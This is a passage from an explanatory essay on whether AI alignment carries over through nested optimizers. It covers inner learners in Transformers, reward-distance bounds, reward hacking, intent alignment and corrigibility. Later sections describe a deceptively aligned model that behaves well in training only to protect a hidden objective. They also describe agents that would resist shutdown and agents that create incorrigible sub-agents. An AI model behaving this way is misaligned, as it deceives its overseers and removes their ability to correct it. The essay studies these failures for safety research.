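This inner objective can also fail in a new setting. Von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained networks ordinary regression problems, written as a sequence of alternating inputs and answers. In training, every item had been evidence about the next, and the networks had learned to pair each item with its successor. They did the same with the regression problems, which for *n* examples produces *n* − 1 spurious pairs, each joining an answer to the unrelated input after it. The learner fitted those pairs too, and its predictions briefly got worse before they improved. This failure is harmless in a least-squares fit, but it has the form of pseudo-alignment.

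Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that earlier work had not shown that large language models work this way. Showing that some setting of the weights carries out gradient descent is much weaker than showing that pre-training on natural text produces such weights. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) likewise distinguishes what Transformers can implement from what training finds. Shen and colleagues calculated that the hand-built weights, scaled up to the language model LLaMa-7B, would make over 99.99 percent of the entries in two of its attention matrices zero, while the real matrices have far fewer zeros.

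Shen and colleagues also compared how in-context learning and gradient descent behave. A gradient step on a whole batch doesn't depend on the order of the examples, but LLaMa-7B's in-context predictions varied when it was given the same eight news-classification examples in ten different orders. In-context learning and fine-tuning on the same examples also changed the model's output probabilities differently. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

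The argument from order works well against the claim that in-context learning is the same as fine-tuning on the examples, but less well against the kind of learner that von Oswald and colleagues found. A network that pairs every item with its successor would also be sensitive to order, because shuffling the examples changes the spurious pairs.

More recent work has mostly changed the question rather than answered it. Behrouz and colleagues hold that in-context learning is a direct consequence of having several levels, but they define it as any adaptation to a context. They include standard attention by rewriting its weighted average of past values as the exact solution to a regression problem. On that definition every Transformer has an inner learner, whether or not it descends a gradient or has an objective that could depart from the training loss. The results of Liu and colleagues are another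 reason for caution, because they show that an inner loss can fail to explain a layer even when engineers put it there deliberately. As of 2026, there is good evidence for a learned inner optimizer in small Transformers on synthetic sequences, but whether large language models have one is an open question.

### Wholes and parts

Discussions of AI alignment also use a similar name for a different hierarchy. In *Hierarchical Agency*, a dialogue with the AI model Claude, Kulveit describes agents composed of other agents, such as a corporation and its departments or a state and its citizens. He calls the whole a superagent and the parts subagents. Using Dennett's intentional stance, he counts the whole and its parts as two layers if it is useful to treat both as agents.

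Kulveit thinks that no good mathematical theory of such systems exists. He wants one that represents every layer by the same type of object, lets layers hold different beliefs, and lets them have goals about one another, as when a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal. A commenter's toy model shows that a group may lack a coherent intention even when each member can be interpreted as having one. If two agents each flip a coin, we can interpret each as intending its choice if we suppose it believes the other will respond to that choice, but no single intention explains both choices.

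The relation between part and whole differs from the relation between trainer and trained. A department is part of its company, and the two exist together and influence each other. Gradient descent and the model it produces are separate, with neither containing the other, and gradient descent can stop while the model keeps running. Kulveit suggests that a trained model might contain one part that tracks helpfulness and another that tracks harmlessness. The same training run would have produced both, and neither would have trained the other. Conflict between them would be a problem within one trained system, so we would not find it by counting trainers and trainees.

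### How many links there are

The number of links now depends on the criterion. The table assumes plain gradient descent unless it mentions momentum.

| System | Links by search | Links by update frequency | Links by part and whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network trained with momentum | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear attention | 0, or 1 if a single gradient step is a search | 1 | 0 |
| Linear attention trained with momentum | 0 or 1, as above | 2 | 0 |
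| Von Oswald and colleagues' deeper Transformers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot and its route-finder | 2 | 1, or 2 if choosing a route is an update | 1, if the route-finder runs inside the model |

Two ways of defining levels can give the same number of links but different links. For the robot, defining levels by update frequency gives one link, between the model's weights and the route-finder's parameters. Defining them by part and whole also gives one link, but it is between the model and the route-finder as agents, and gradient descent is left out.

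Ordering levels by update speed can be badly misleading, as linear attention trained with momentum shows. From fastest to slowest, its levels are the memory, the momentum and the three learned matrices. Momentum is therefore adjacent to the memory, although the matrices determine what the memory stores. Asking whether the memory's objective is aligned with momentum's means asking whether matching keys to values agrees with following recent gradients, and the answer doesn't matter. Momentum also disappears when training ends, so the number of levels falls without any change in what the model does.

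The claim that every adjacent pair is aligned can therefore be true by one criterion, false by another and nearly meaningless by a third. *A Phylogeny of Agents* describes a similar ambiguity in a fully automated company of AI systems. An observer may treat the company as a market or as a single agent that maximizes utility, and the company can count as aligned under one description and misaligned under another.

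Search is the criterion to use for inner alignment because it is the only one of the three that guarantees that one level selects the other and that both have objectives. Update frequency still helps decide where to look, because a component that changes quickly, such as the weights of a model that keeps learning after deployment, may contain a learner that nobody has counted. Whether that component adds a link between levels depends on what its updates search for.

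## Which alignment relations are transitive

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Heavier than" is transitive, but "lives next door to" is not. Researchers have used "aligned" for several relations between objectives, only some of which are transitive. Anyone who has checked the links between O0 and O1 and between O1 and O2 therefore needs to know which relation the checks established.

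Most of the mathematics comes from research comparing true reward functions with proxies for them. Applying it to O0, O1 and O2 is new, as are the proofs and worked examples below without a cited source.

### The same objective in different units

In the strictest sense, two objectives are aligned if they rank all policies in the same order. The simplest case is two objectives that differ only in their units, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. If O1 = λO0 + *c* and O2 = μO1 + *d*, with λ and μ both positive, then

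$$O_2 = \mu\lambda\, O_0 + (\mu c + d)$$

Since μλ is also positive, O2 is O0 in a third set of units. This relation is transitive over any number of links.

When an agent collects rewards over many steps, two objectives can also differ by potential shaping. Shaping assigns a number Φ(*s*) to each state *s* and adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. A robot might gain a bonus for entering a room and lose it on leaving. Over a long route the additions cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting point, so the best policies stay the same. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by positive scaling and shaping, and they prove that this equivalence is transitive.

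*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) allows one further difference between objectives that rank all policies alike, and this difference depends on the environment. Suppose an action leads to the kitchen or the hall with equal probability. O0 gives a reward of 1 for either room, while O1 gives 2 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall, so the action's expected reward is 1 under both. If the action instead leads to the kitchen 90 percent of the time, its expected reward is still 1 under O0 but rises to 1.8 under O1. Two objectives can rank all policies alike in one environment and differently in another, so transitivity holds only if both links hold in the same environment.

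Hubinger's 2020 definition is less demanding and is not transitive. Under it, a mesa-optimizer is aligned if its favorite policy does nothing bad by the base objective. Suppose a robot can leave a building by the door or a window. O0 accepts only the door, O1 prefers the door but also accepts the window, and O2 prefers the window. O1 is then aligned with O0, and O2 with O1, but O2 is not aligned with O0. This can happen because the definition covers only O1's favorite option, so O1 can accept other options that O0 rejects, and O2 can prefer one of those.

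### Distances between objectives

Learned objectives rarely match exactly, so it is more useful to ask how far apart the ends of a chain can be if adjacent objectives are close. If distance is the size of the difference between two rewards, the distance between the ends is at most the sum of the distances between adjacent levels. But this distance does not measure alignment. As Skalse and colleagues point out in the STARC paper, it places a tiny reward and its exact negative very close together, although they rank policies in opposite orders.

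Gleave and colleagues proposed a better distance, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first rewrites each reward in a standard form that removes any shaping. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen collection of moves from one state to another, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so going through an intermediate point is never shorter than going directly:

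$$D(O_0, O_2) \le D(O_0, O_1) + D(O_1, O_2)$$

If each link in a chain of *n* links has an EPIC distance of at most *e*, then by the triangle inequality the ends are at most *ne* apart. Closeness is therefore not strictly transitive, since the ends may be farther apart than any two neighbors, but the distance between them grows at most linearly with the number of links. EPIC distances never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once *ne* reaches 1. With a distance of 0.05 per link, that takes twenty links.

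Gleave and colleagues considered a similar structure, with a proxy reward in the position of O1. If the true reward is hard to consult, researchers can learn a proxy within ε of it and compare all other learned rewards with the proxy, which adds at most ε to each distance.

A small distance between two objectives matters only if it limits regret, the usual measure of how much value is lost by O0's standard when a policy is selected for another objective. Gleave and colleagues bound the regret of the best policies by the EPIC distance times a factor that grows with the numerical size of the reward. Skalse and colleagues argue that this factor should depend on the gap in value between the best and worst policies, since regret cannot exceed that gap, and they prove that EPIC has no bound of this kind.

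Their own family of distances, STARC, does have such a bound. Write *J*₀(π) for the expected total reward of policy π under O0. Combining their theorem with the triangle inequality gives, for a chain of *n* links,

$$J_0(\pi) - J_0(\pi') \le U \cdot \big(\max J_0 - \min J_0\big) \cdot n e$$

whenever the innermost objective rates π′ at least as highly as π. *U* is a constant that does not depend on which rewards are being compared. The bound covers every change of policy that the innermost objective favors, however strong the optimizer that makes the change. Skalse and colleagues also prove a bound in the other direction: if the distance is not zero, some such change will cost at least a fixed fraction of it.

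STARC also correlated better with regret in experiments. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation was 0.856 for the version of STARC most similar to EPIC and 0.778 for EPIC itself. But the distance is harder to estimate in larger environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, although the true distance is zero. The estimate for the reward's exact negative was 1.71, so the estimates still ranked the rewards correctly. Skalse and colleagues attribute the excess to sampling noise, which the method turns into extra distance. Adding such estimates along a chain also adds this noise at every link.

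### Correlation

The effect of a middle level is easiest to see in the correlations themselves. Suppose that O0, O1 and O2 each assign a score to every situation in some fixed collection, and rescale the scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let *a* be the correlation between O0 and O1, and *b* the correlation between O1 and O2. Following a proof in the LessWrong post *when is correlation transitive*, each end can be split into a multiple of O1 and a remainder that is uncorrelated with O1:

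$$O_0 = a\,O_1 + \sqrt{1-a^2}\;U, \qquad O_2 = b\,O_1 + \sqrt{1-b^2}\;V$$

*U* and *V* are the errors at the two links, also rescaled to a variance of 1. Multiplying the two equations and averaging over situations gives

$$\rho(O_0,O_2) = ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;\rho(U,V)$$

The two link correlations determine everything in this formula except ρ(*U*, *V*), the correlation between the errors, which can be anything from −1 to 1. With *a* = *b* = 0.9, the first term is 0.81 and the square root is 0.19. The correlation between the ends therefore lies between 0.62 and 1.

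For longer chains, we can treat each correlation as the cosine of an angle, with 0.9 corresponding to about 25.84°. Angles also obey the triangle inequality, and in the worst case every link turns the objective in the same direction, so the angles add. The guaranteed minimum correlation after *n* links is therefore the cosine of *n* times 25.84°, which is 0.216 after three links and −0.231 after four.

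A more familiar estimate is 0.9 to the power *n*. To see when it holds, write each new objective as 0.9 times the one above it plus an error *E*:

$$O_k = 0.9\,O_{k-1} + \sqrt{0.19}\;E_k$$

$$\rho(O_0,O_k) = 0.9\,\rho(O_0,O_{k-1}) + \sqrt{0.19}\;\rho(O_0,E_k)$$

If the new error is uncorrelated with O0, the last term is zero and each link multiplies the correlation by 0.9. *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (Cook, 2019) gives the geometric version for two links, and there the product is exact if the two turns are at right angles.

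| Links, each with correlation 0.9 | Unrelated errors | Guaranteed minimum | Minimum implied by adding EPIC distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.620 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.216 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.656 | −0.231 | −0.600 |

The last column is lower because EPIC measures the straight-line distance between two points on a sphere, while the angle measures distance along the surface. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (Schubert, 2021) shows that the straight-line bound is valid but looser than necessary. If every pair of neighbors has a correlation of 0.9, the angles can add up to more than 180° after seven links, so the two ends could be exact opposites.

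If two links are equally strong, they guarantee a positive correlation between the ends only when each link's correlation is above about 0.707. Suppose O0 rewards closeness to a door, O2 rewards bright light, and the two are uncorrelated and vary equally. If O1 is their sum, it has a correlation of 0.707 with each, but for different reasons, and O0 and O2 remain uncorrelated. With ten equally strong links, each correlation has to exceed 0.988.

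If the loss at a link is measured as 1 − ρ, the total loss across several links can exceed the sum of their individual losses. Two links that each lose 0.1 can together lose 0.38, almost four times the loss at one link. Dubrovskiy (2022) proves in *Quasi-triangle inequality for absolute correlation distance* that a distance based on the absolute value of the correlation obeys the triangle inequality only if the sum on the larger side is doubled. When *n* links each have the same small loss, the total is roughly *n*² times that loss in the worst case and roughly *n* times if the errors are unrelated.

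### Unhackability

Another definition of alignment requires that improving one objective never worsens the other. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. A tie under one reward is therefore compatible with any ranking under the other.

Unhackability is not transitive. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a constant reward, which ties every policy and so is unhackable with respect to every other reward. A middle objective that ranks nothing is an extreme case, but one tie is enough. Suppose there are three policies with these values:

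| Policy | O0 | O1 | O2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| *b* | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| *c* | 1 | 1 | 1 |

O1 ties *a* and *b*, the only pair on which it differs from O0 or O2, so it never strictly disagrees with either. But O0 ranks *a* above *b* and O2 ranks *b* above *a*, so the pair O0 and O2 is hackable. Checking O2 against O1 cannot detect this reversal because O1 has no preference between the two.

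The paper's example of a cleaning robot extends to a more natural chain. A human wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned and values them equally. The middle objective leaves out the kitchen and the innermost one also leaves out the bedroom:

| Objective | Attic | Bedroom | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| O0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| O1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| O2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Skalse and colleagues state that O0 and O1 are unhackable, and that O0 and O2 are hackable. O1 and O2 are also unhackable. Whenever one set of rooms scores higher than another by O2, the higher-scoring set contains the attic and the other doesn't. The set with the attic is then worth at least 1 by O1, and the other is worth at most 1, so O1 never reverses the ranking. Each objective leaves out one room that the previous one counts, and each adjacent pair is unhackable. But O2 leaves out two rooms that O0 counts, so a robot that switches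 from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic scores higher by O2 and loses a room by O0.

Skalse and colleagues also define a stricter relation, called simplification. O1 is a simplification of O0 if three conditions hold:

1. If O0 ranks one policy below another, O1 ranks it below or ties them.
2. If O0 ties two policies, so does O1.
3. O1 ties at least one pair that O0 does not.

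A simplification can therefore merge policies that the original distinguishes, but it cannot introduce a new distinction.

This relation is transitive. Suppose O1 simplifies O0 and O2 simplifies O1. If O0 ranks one policy below another, O1 either does the same or ties them. If O1 ranks it below, O2 does the same or ties them, by condition 1. If O1 ties them, O2 ties them too, by condition 2. If O0 ties two policies, O1 ties them, and so O2 does too. O1 also ties some pair that O0 distinguishes, and O2 must tie that pair as well. All three conditions therefore hold between O0 and O2.

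In the table of three policies, O1 simplifies O0, but O2 does not simplify O1 because O2 ranks two policies that O1 treats as equal. Skalse and colleagues note that two rewards are always unhackable if both simplify the same middle reward, but can be hackable if the middle reward simplifies both. A middle objective therefore rules out hacking between the outer two if it makes every distinction they make, but not if it misses some of them.

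Simplification is transitive, but each step merges at least two groups of tied policies, so a chain that starts with *m* distinct values can have at most *m* − 1 links. In a chain of that length, the innermost objective gives every policy the same value, so it is unhackable with respect to O0 but useless for choosing a policy.

These examples also depend on a finite list of policies. If a robot may choose at random, it can follow *a* with probability 0.9 and *c* otherwise. In the table of three policies, this mixture scores 2.8 under O0 and 1.9 under O1, while *b* scores 2 under both, so O0 and O1 become hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy alike or one of them is constant. For objectives that are not constant, unhackability over the full set is therefore the strict relation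 of sameness, which is transitive.

They consider their definition arguably too strict because it counts a pair as hackable even if no training process would find a policy that reveals the conflict. Their example is a dishwashing agent that could in principle solve climate change, which would earn a low proxy reward and a high true reward. So a hackable pair of ends shows that a conflict is possible, but training may never produce a policy that reveals it.

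### Agreement on test data

In practice, developers can usually compare objectives only in the situations they have tested. Two objectives agree on a set of situations if their verdicts are the same in every one. If O0 and O1 agree on the set *T*₁, and O1 and O2 agree on the set *T*₂, then O0 and O2 must agree wherever the sets overlap. They may disagree elsewhere, because at least one of the two agreements doesn't cover those situations. For example, O2 may differ from O1, and therefore from O0, in a situation that belongs only to *T*₁.

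Agreement on test data is therefore transitive if developers test both links on the same situations. The robot doesn't meet this condition, because gradient descent compared reaching doors with seeking red in the training mazes, while the model later selected its route-finder in a new building. The two sets of situations don't overlap, so even perfect agreement in each would imply nothing about whether O0 and O2 agree.

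If each test covers 90 percent of the situations that will arise in use, two tests share at least 80 percent of those situations, and four share at least 60 percent. If the tests' gaps are independent, four tests share about 66 percent.

Even within a test, two rankings may lead to the same behavior but agree only on the top choice. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who ranks three states A, B, C and an agent that has learned the ranking A, C, B. The agent goes to A when it can, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the state the user likes least.

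The overlap is also likely to be smallest where it matters most. The STARC paper observes that good results on a test set support a learned reward only on that set's distribution, and that optimizing the reward necessarily changes the distribution. This can happen at each level of a nested learner. For example, a model that seeks red will visit different places from one that seeks doors, so its route-finder will learn in different places too.

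Reward distances do not remove this difficulty, because EPIC measures correlation over a coverage distribution that someone has to choose. A narrow distribution leaves out moves that a later learner may make. According to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), a broad one evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. The triangle inequality also requires all the distances in a chain to use the same distribution, so a distance measured in the mazes cannot be added to one measured in the building.

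### From close objectives to good outcomes

A high correlation between O0 and a learned objective can still lead to a terrible result if the optimizer is strong. Suppose O0 scores 1,000 options from 1 to 1,000, and the learned objective gives the same scores except that it gives the worst option 1,001. The correlation between the two objectives is about 0.994, which EPIC's formula converts to a distance of only 0.055. An optimizer that draws ten options at random and keeps the one the learned objective scores highest will pick the worst option 1 percent of the time, while one that searches all 1,000 will always pick it.

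This doesn't contradict the bounds on regret, because they contain constants that can be large. The bound by Gleave and colleagues includes a factor *K*, which accounts for an optimizer visiting some moves far more often than the coverage distribution does. In this example, a uniform distribution gives each option a weight of 1 in 1,000 and the strong optimizer puts all its weight on one, so *K* is 1,000 and the bound permits even the worst outcome. In a fixed environment, the STARC bound guarantees a good outcome if the distance is small enough. That threshold depends on *U*, and in a chain of *n* links, the distance across each link must be *n* times smaller to get the same guarantee.

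Limited competence can also spoil the result. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study principals who delegate their choices to agents in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, and they measure alignment separately from capability. They define alignment as 1 minus half the distance between two utility functions, after rescaling both to a common form. An agent's capability is the fraction of the attainable range of its own utility that it secures, given what the others do, so an agent that secures 90 percent of this range has a capability of 0.9.

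Sourbut and colleagues' alignment measure uses a distance, so the misalignment between the ends of a chain is also at most the sum of the misalignments at each link. If two links each score 0.95, the ends score at least 0.90, provided that all the comparisons use the same set of outcomes. But Sourbut and colleagues also prove that alignment and capability can occur in any combination. A robot can therefore have identical objectives at all three levels and still get lost because its route-finder searches badly.

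Their bound on a principal's loss has one part for misalignment and another for the agent's failure to achieve its own goals. The two parts can also interact. In the example with 1,000 options, the weak optimizer's limited search usually protects the user from the faulty score, so a more capable optimizer produces a worse outcome even with the same alignment.

Sourbut and colleagues also show that when several agents act together, arbitrarily small departures from rational play can reduce everyone's welfare almost to its minimum. This means we cannot assume that small failures of competence stay small in a nested learner, but it does not establish that they compound there, because the proof covers agents that act side by side, not levels that select one another.

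### The game of telephone

In *Alignment Problems All the Way Down*, Barnett compares nested optimizers to a game of telephone, suggesting that the objective becomes less correlated with the base objective at each level. The correlation formula shows when this decline is certain, when it is the best guess, and when it is only possible.

The second step is certain to lose alignment with O0 if the second link is much weaker than the first. For O2 to be closer to O0 than O1 is, the angle between O1 and O2 must be less than twice the angle between O0 and O1. For example, if O1 has a correlation of 0.9 with O0, and O2 has a correlation below 0.62 with O1, then O2 must be further from O0 than O1 is. Above 0.62, the two correlations don't determine whether the second step loses alignment.

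*When is correlation transitive* proves that if three objectives are random directions with known correlations *a* and *b* between adjacent ones, the average correlation between the first and last is *ab*. Someone who knows only those two correlations, and has no reason to think the errors are related, should therefore expect Barnett's gradual fading. Two correlations of 0.9 would give an average of 0.81, and two of 0.3 would give 0.09.

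If the errors are related, the result can be better or worse than the product. The errors can cancel, as they do by luck in Barnett's large maze with the exit in the far corner, or they can reinforce each other. In the robot's case, each step replaced a goal with something easier to detect. If both searches tend to find easy substitutes, the second error may lead further away from doors, and the product would be too optimistic. The searches could share this tendency if the mesa-optimizer had the same bias towards simplicity as gradient descent, which Barnett thinks would not be surprising.

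The causal order of the levels does not settle whether alignment is transitive. A commenter under the correlation post argued that correlation often passes through a mediator, a variable that transmits one variable's effect to another. O1 looks like a mediator, since O0 shapes O1 and O1 shapes O2. But even if O0 influences O2 only through O1, the two training processes may have the same bias, so their errors can still be related.

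Barnett's illustration is weaker than the general idea. He notes that happiness, food and sex still correlate reasonably well with reproductive success, whereas the number of paperclips in the universe does not. But maximizing paperclips is also a poor match for human happiness, so the second link is itself broken. The example shows the effect of one bad link, not how alignment with the original objective can gradually weaken across a series of good links.

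The alignment factors α in Harris's capability formula multiply along a chain because each α is defined as the ratio of what two optimizers achieve. They multiply whether or not the errors are related, so the multiplication does not support the telephone comparison, in which objectives fade along the chain.

Which case applies depends on the correlation between the errors, which no test of a single link can reveal. If each link has a correlation of 0.9, the correlation between O2 and O0 is at least 0.62. Narrowing the range further requires either comparing O2 with O0 directly or knowing something about how the two errors arose.

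## Chains of systems that try to do what the level above wants

Comparing two systems' objectives shows how closely they agree, but not whether one system is trying to serve the other. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) defined an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. Researchers often call this intent alignment.

Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. The assistant can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or not know that the employer would mind it. The assistant may even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. The assistant still counts as aligned in all these cases, because Christiano's definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability.

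A trained model can therefore be aligned with its designers and still produce a misaligned inner learner. But suppose the learner is also aligned with the model, in the sense that it tries to do what the model wants. Does it then try to do what the designers want?

### De dicto and de re

Many sentences about beliefs and wishes have two readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* gives the philosopher W. V. Quine's example, "Ralph believes that someone is a spy". On the de dicto reading, Ralph believes that there are spies, as most people do. On the de re reading, there is a particular person whom Ralph believes to be a spy.

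Christiano intends his definition of alignment de dicto. Suppose an AI thinks its operator likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts this AI as aligned because it is trying to do whatever the operator wants and is mistaken about what that is. On a de re reading, it would not count as aligned, because it is trying to buy apples and the operator doesn't want apples.

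In a de dicto report, replacing one description with another can make a true report false, even if both refer to the same thing. Ralph may believe that the man he saw in a trench coat is a spy. If that man is the mayor and Ralph doesn't know it, it does not follow that Ralph believes the mayor is a spy.

We can't infer end-to-end alignment from two aligned links. The inner learner is trying to do "what the model wants", and we can't simply replace that description with "what the designers want".

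### Ana, her assistant and the drone

Christiano's fruit example extends to three parties. Ana prefers oranges. Her AI assistant is trying to do what she wants, but it believes she prefers apples. The assistant has a delivery drone, which is trying to do what the assistant wants. The assistant asks for apples, and the drone brings them.

The assistant is trying to do what Ana wants, despite its mistake about the fruit. The drone is trying to do what the assistant wants, and it succeeds. But the drone has not done what Ana wants, and it wasn't trying to, because her wishes are not part of its goal.

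If the assistant had guessed correctly, the drone would have brought oranges, but it still would not have been trying to do what Ana wants. The assistant's mistake explains why Ana got the wrong fruit, but intent alignment would fail to be transitive in this chain even if nobody had made a mistake.

The assistant wants apples only as a way of pleasing Ana, so whether a faithful drone would also serve Ana depends on how we read "what the assistant wants". Christiano concedes that this part of his definition is even more problematic than "trying". It could mean the request, which is for apples, or the purpose behind it, which is for Ana to have fruit she likes. A drone that understood the purpose and saw "no apples" on Ana's shopping list would bring oranges or check with the assistant. Christiano expects an aligned AI to decide whether to ask by weighing how important the choice is, how confident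 it is and how annoying the question would be.

Serving the purpose makes the chain work better, but the drone still serves Ana only as long as the assistant does. If someone reprogrammed the assistant to please the grocer, a faithful drone would start working for the grocer too.

### The missing premise

The chain needs one more premise: the drone must aim at what Ana wants and treat the assistant's wishes as evidence about it.

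Suppose that Ana is equally likely to prefer apples or oranges, and that the assistant identifies her preference correctly 80 percent of the time. When it asks for apples, the probability that she prefers them is 80 percent, so the drone sets off to buy apples, just as an obedient drone would. On the way it finds an old receipt for oranges, which is nine times as likely to exist if Ana prefers oranges. If the receipt and the assistant's error are independent, the odds in favor of oranges are now

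$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times 9 = 2.25$$

which is a probability of about 69 percent. The drone buys oranges, while an obedient drone would still buy apples.

The extra premise gives the right result, but it does so by assuming that the drone is already aligned with Ana. The assistant only supplies information about her wishes.

The off-switch game, a model by Hadfield-Menell and co-workers, relies on the same idea. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), an AI that maximizes a human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is will let the human shut it down, because the request is evidence that shutting down is best. This does not always hold when the parties have only partial information. It also requires an AI that is already trying to maximize the human's utility, which Hudson calls a difficult open problem.

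The middle system may also be unable to build a learner with the right aim. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) considers an agent that designs a more intelligent successor. An agent that cannot write out exactly what it wants will struggle to guarantee that even a non-malicious successor helps. The successor will face situations the original agent could not understand, and it may have to respect goals it can see are inconsistent.

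Treating the middle level as evidence also does not correct one kind of error. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes programmers who build an agent to maximize the internal satisfaction of all humans, expecting to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The agent is uncertain about what satisfies people, but not about whether satisfaction is the right goal. It would therefore be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but would resist if the programmers tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people.

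The drone could have the same problem. If it interprets "what Ana wants" as whatever she eats fastest, messages from Ana and her assistant will improve its estimates of how fast she eats but will not change that interpretation.

### Pointers, copies and deception

The distinction between a description and what it currently refers to also matters for O0, O1 and O2. An internally aligned system has the objective of the level above built in, a corrigibly aligned system points to its own model of that objective, and a deceptively aligned system uses such a model only to pursue something else. Each kind of alignment can hold between O0 and O1 or between O1 and O2.

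The table shows what follows for the inner learner if a deceptive system's real objective differs from the one directly above it and a corrigibly aligned system's model is accurate. The second assumption is based on Hubinger and colleagues' classing of corrigible alignment as robust, and the table lists where the result depends on it.

| Trained model's relation to O0 | Inner learner's relation to O1 | Is the learner aligned with O0? | What the answer depends on |
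|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Internal | Yes | Definitions alone |
| Internal | Corrigible | Yes | An accurate model of O1 |
| Corrigible | Copies the pointer | Yes | An accurate model of O0 |
| Corrigible | Copies what the pointer currently picks out | No, if corrections are possible (pseudo-aligned at best) | Definitions, plus an accurate model of O0 for any match before a correction |
| Corrigible | Corrigible | Yes, including after corrections | Both systems keeping their models up to date |
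| Internal | Deceptive | No | Definitions alone |
| Corrigible | Deceptive | No | An accurate model of O0 |
| Deceptive | Internal or corrigible | No | Definitions, plus an accurate model of O1 if corrigible |
| Deceptive | Deceptive | Could be either | The learner's real objective |
| Misaligned | Bypasses O1 and points to O0 | Yes | An accurate model of O0 |

Suppose the maze robot's designers change the reward from reaching any door to reaching a fire exit. If the trained model is corrigibly aligned, its objective is whatever the designers' reward measures, and if the route-finder is corrigibly aligned with the model, its objective is whatever the model is pursuing. The correction can then reach the route-finder through the model, without anyone retraining the route-finder.

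The correction may take time. If the model checks the reward every hour and the route-finder checks the model every ten minutes, the route-finder may spend up to 70 minutes looking for ordinary doors. The definition of corrigible alignment doesn't specify how often either system checks, so prompt correction is an assumption about behavior. Correction also requires both systems to point to the level above. If the model has "reach any door" built in, a route-finder that points to the model will keep looking for any door.

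Now suppose the route-finder instead copied the model's target, "reach any door", when it was built. The two objectives matched then, but after the correction the model seeks fire exits while the route-finder still seeks any door. Hudson lists three reasons why developers might need to change an AI's goal: they specified it wrongly, the AI learned it wrongly, or what they want has changed. In all three cases, a working pointer passes on the change, unlike a fixed copy.

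If corrections were possible, the copy was only pseudo-aligned, not internally aligned, even before the correction made it stale. Robust alignment requires agreement in the situations that may follow, including a correction. A test on ordinary mazes could not have revealed the pseudo-alignment. Copying the pointer itself would have avoided the problem.

If the model is deceptive, a stronger second link makes the route-finder less aligned with O0. Suppose the model's objective is to reach red things, and it goes to doors during training only to keep training from changing that objective. A route-finder that is truly aligned with the model also aims at red things, so it is by definition misaligned with O0, however well the model behaves in training. Whether the route-finder would behave equally well depends on what information it has and how it acts.

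If the route-finder is deceptive towards a deceptive model, we know from the definitions only that its real objective differs from O1. That objective could be reaching blue things or O0 itself. Two deceptive links can therefore produce a route-finder aligned with O0, but there is no reason to expect this.

A route-finder can also bypass a misaligned model without deceiving it. Suppose the model wants red things, but the route-finder has read the designers' instructions and openly plans routes to doors. O2 is not aligned with O1, and O1 is not aligned with O0, yet O2 is aligned with O0. An engineer who checked only adjacent levels for alignment would reject the route-finder, even though it is the only part of the robot pursuing the right goal.

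This is the missing premise from the fruit example, stated in terms of objectives. A learner that points to O0 can still use the model, which may contain more information about O0 than the learner does. If the learner ignores the model, the result depends entirely on how well the learner represents O0 by itself.

### Passing corrections down the chain

In research on the closely related problem of corrigibility, Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, such as its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. This describes how the agent responds to people, whereas corrigible alignment is a way for an objective to refer to the one above it.

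Soares and colleagues also require that a corrigible agent create only corrigible agents. The programmers must still be able to correct the whole system as it builds new parts. A sub-agent that obeys its parent but ignores the programmers would not qualify, so obedience between adjacent levels is not enough.

An agent that accepts its own shutdown may still create sub-agents that resist shutdown. One early proposal, utility indifference, adjusts an agent's utility so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing a press of its shutdown button. But Carey and Everitt (2023) note in *Human Control* that such an agent may have no incentive to avoid creating incorrigible sub-agents. A later version, causal indifference, provides that incentive. It makes the agent prepare for every kind of instruction it might receive, and an uncontrollable sub-agent would leave it unprepared for an instruction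 to shut down.

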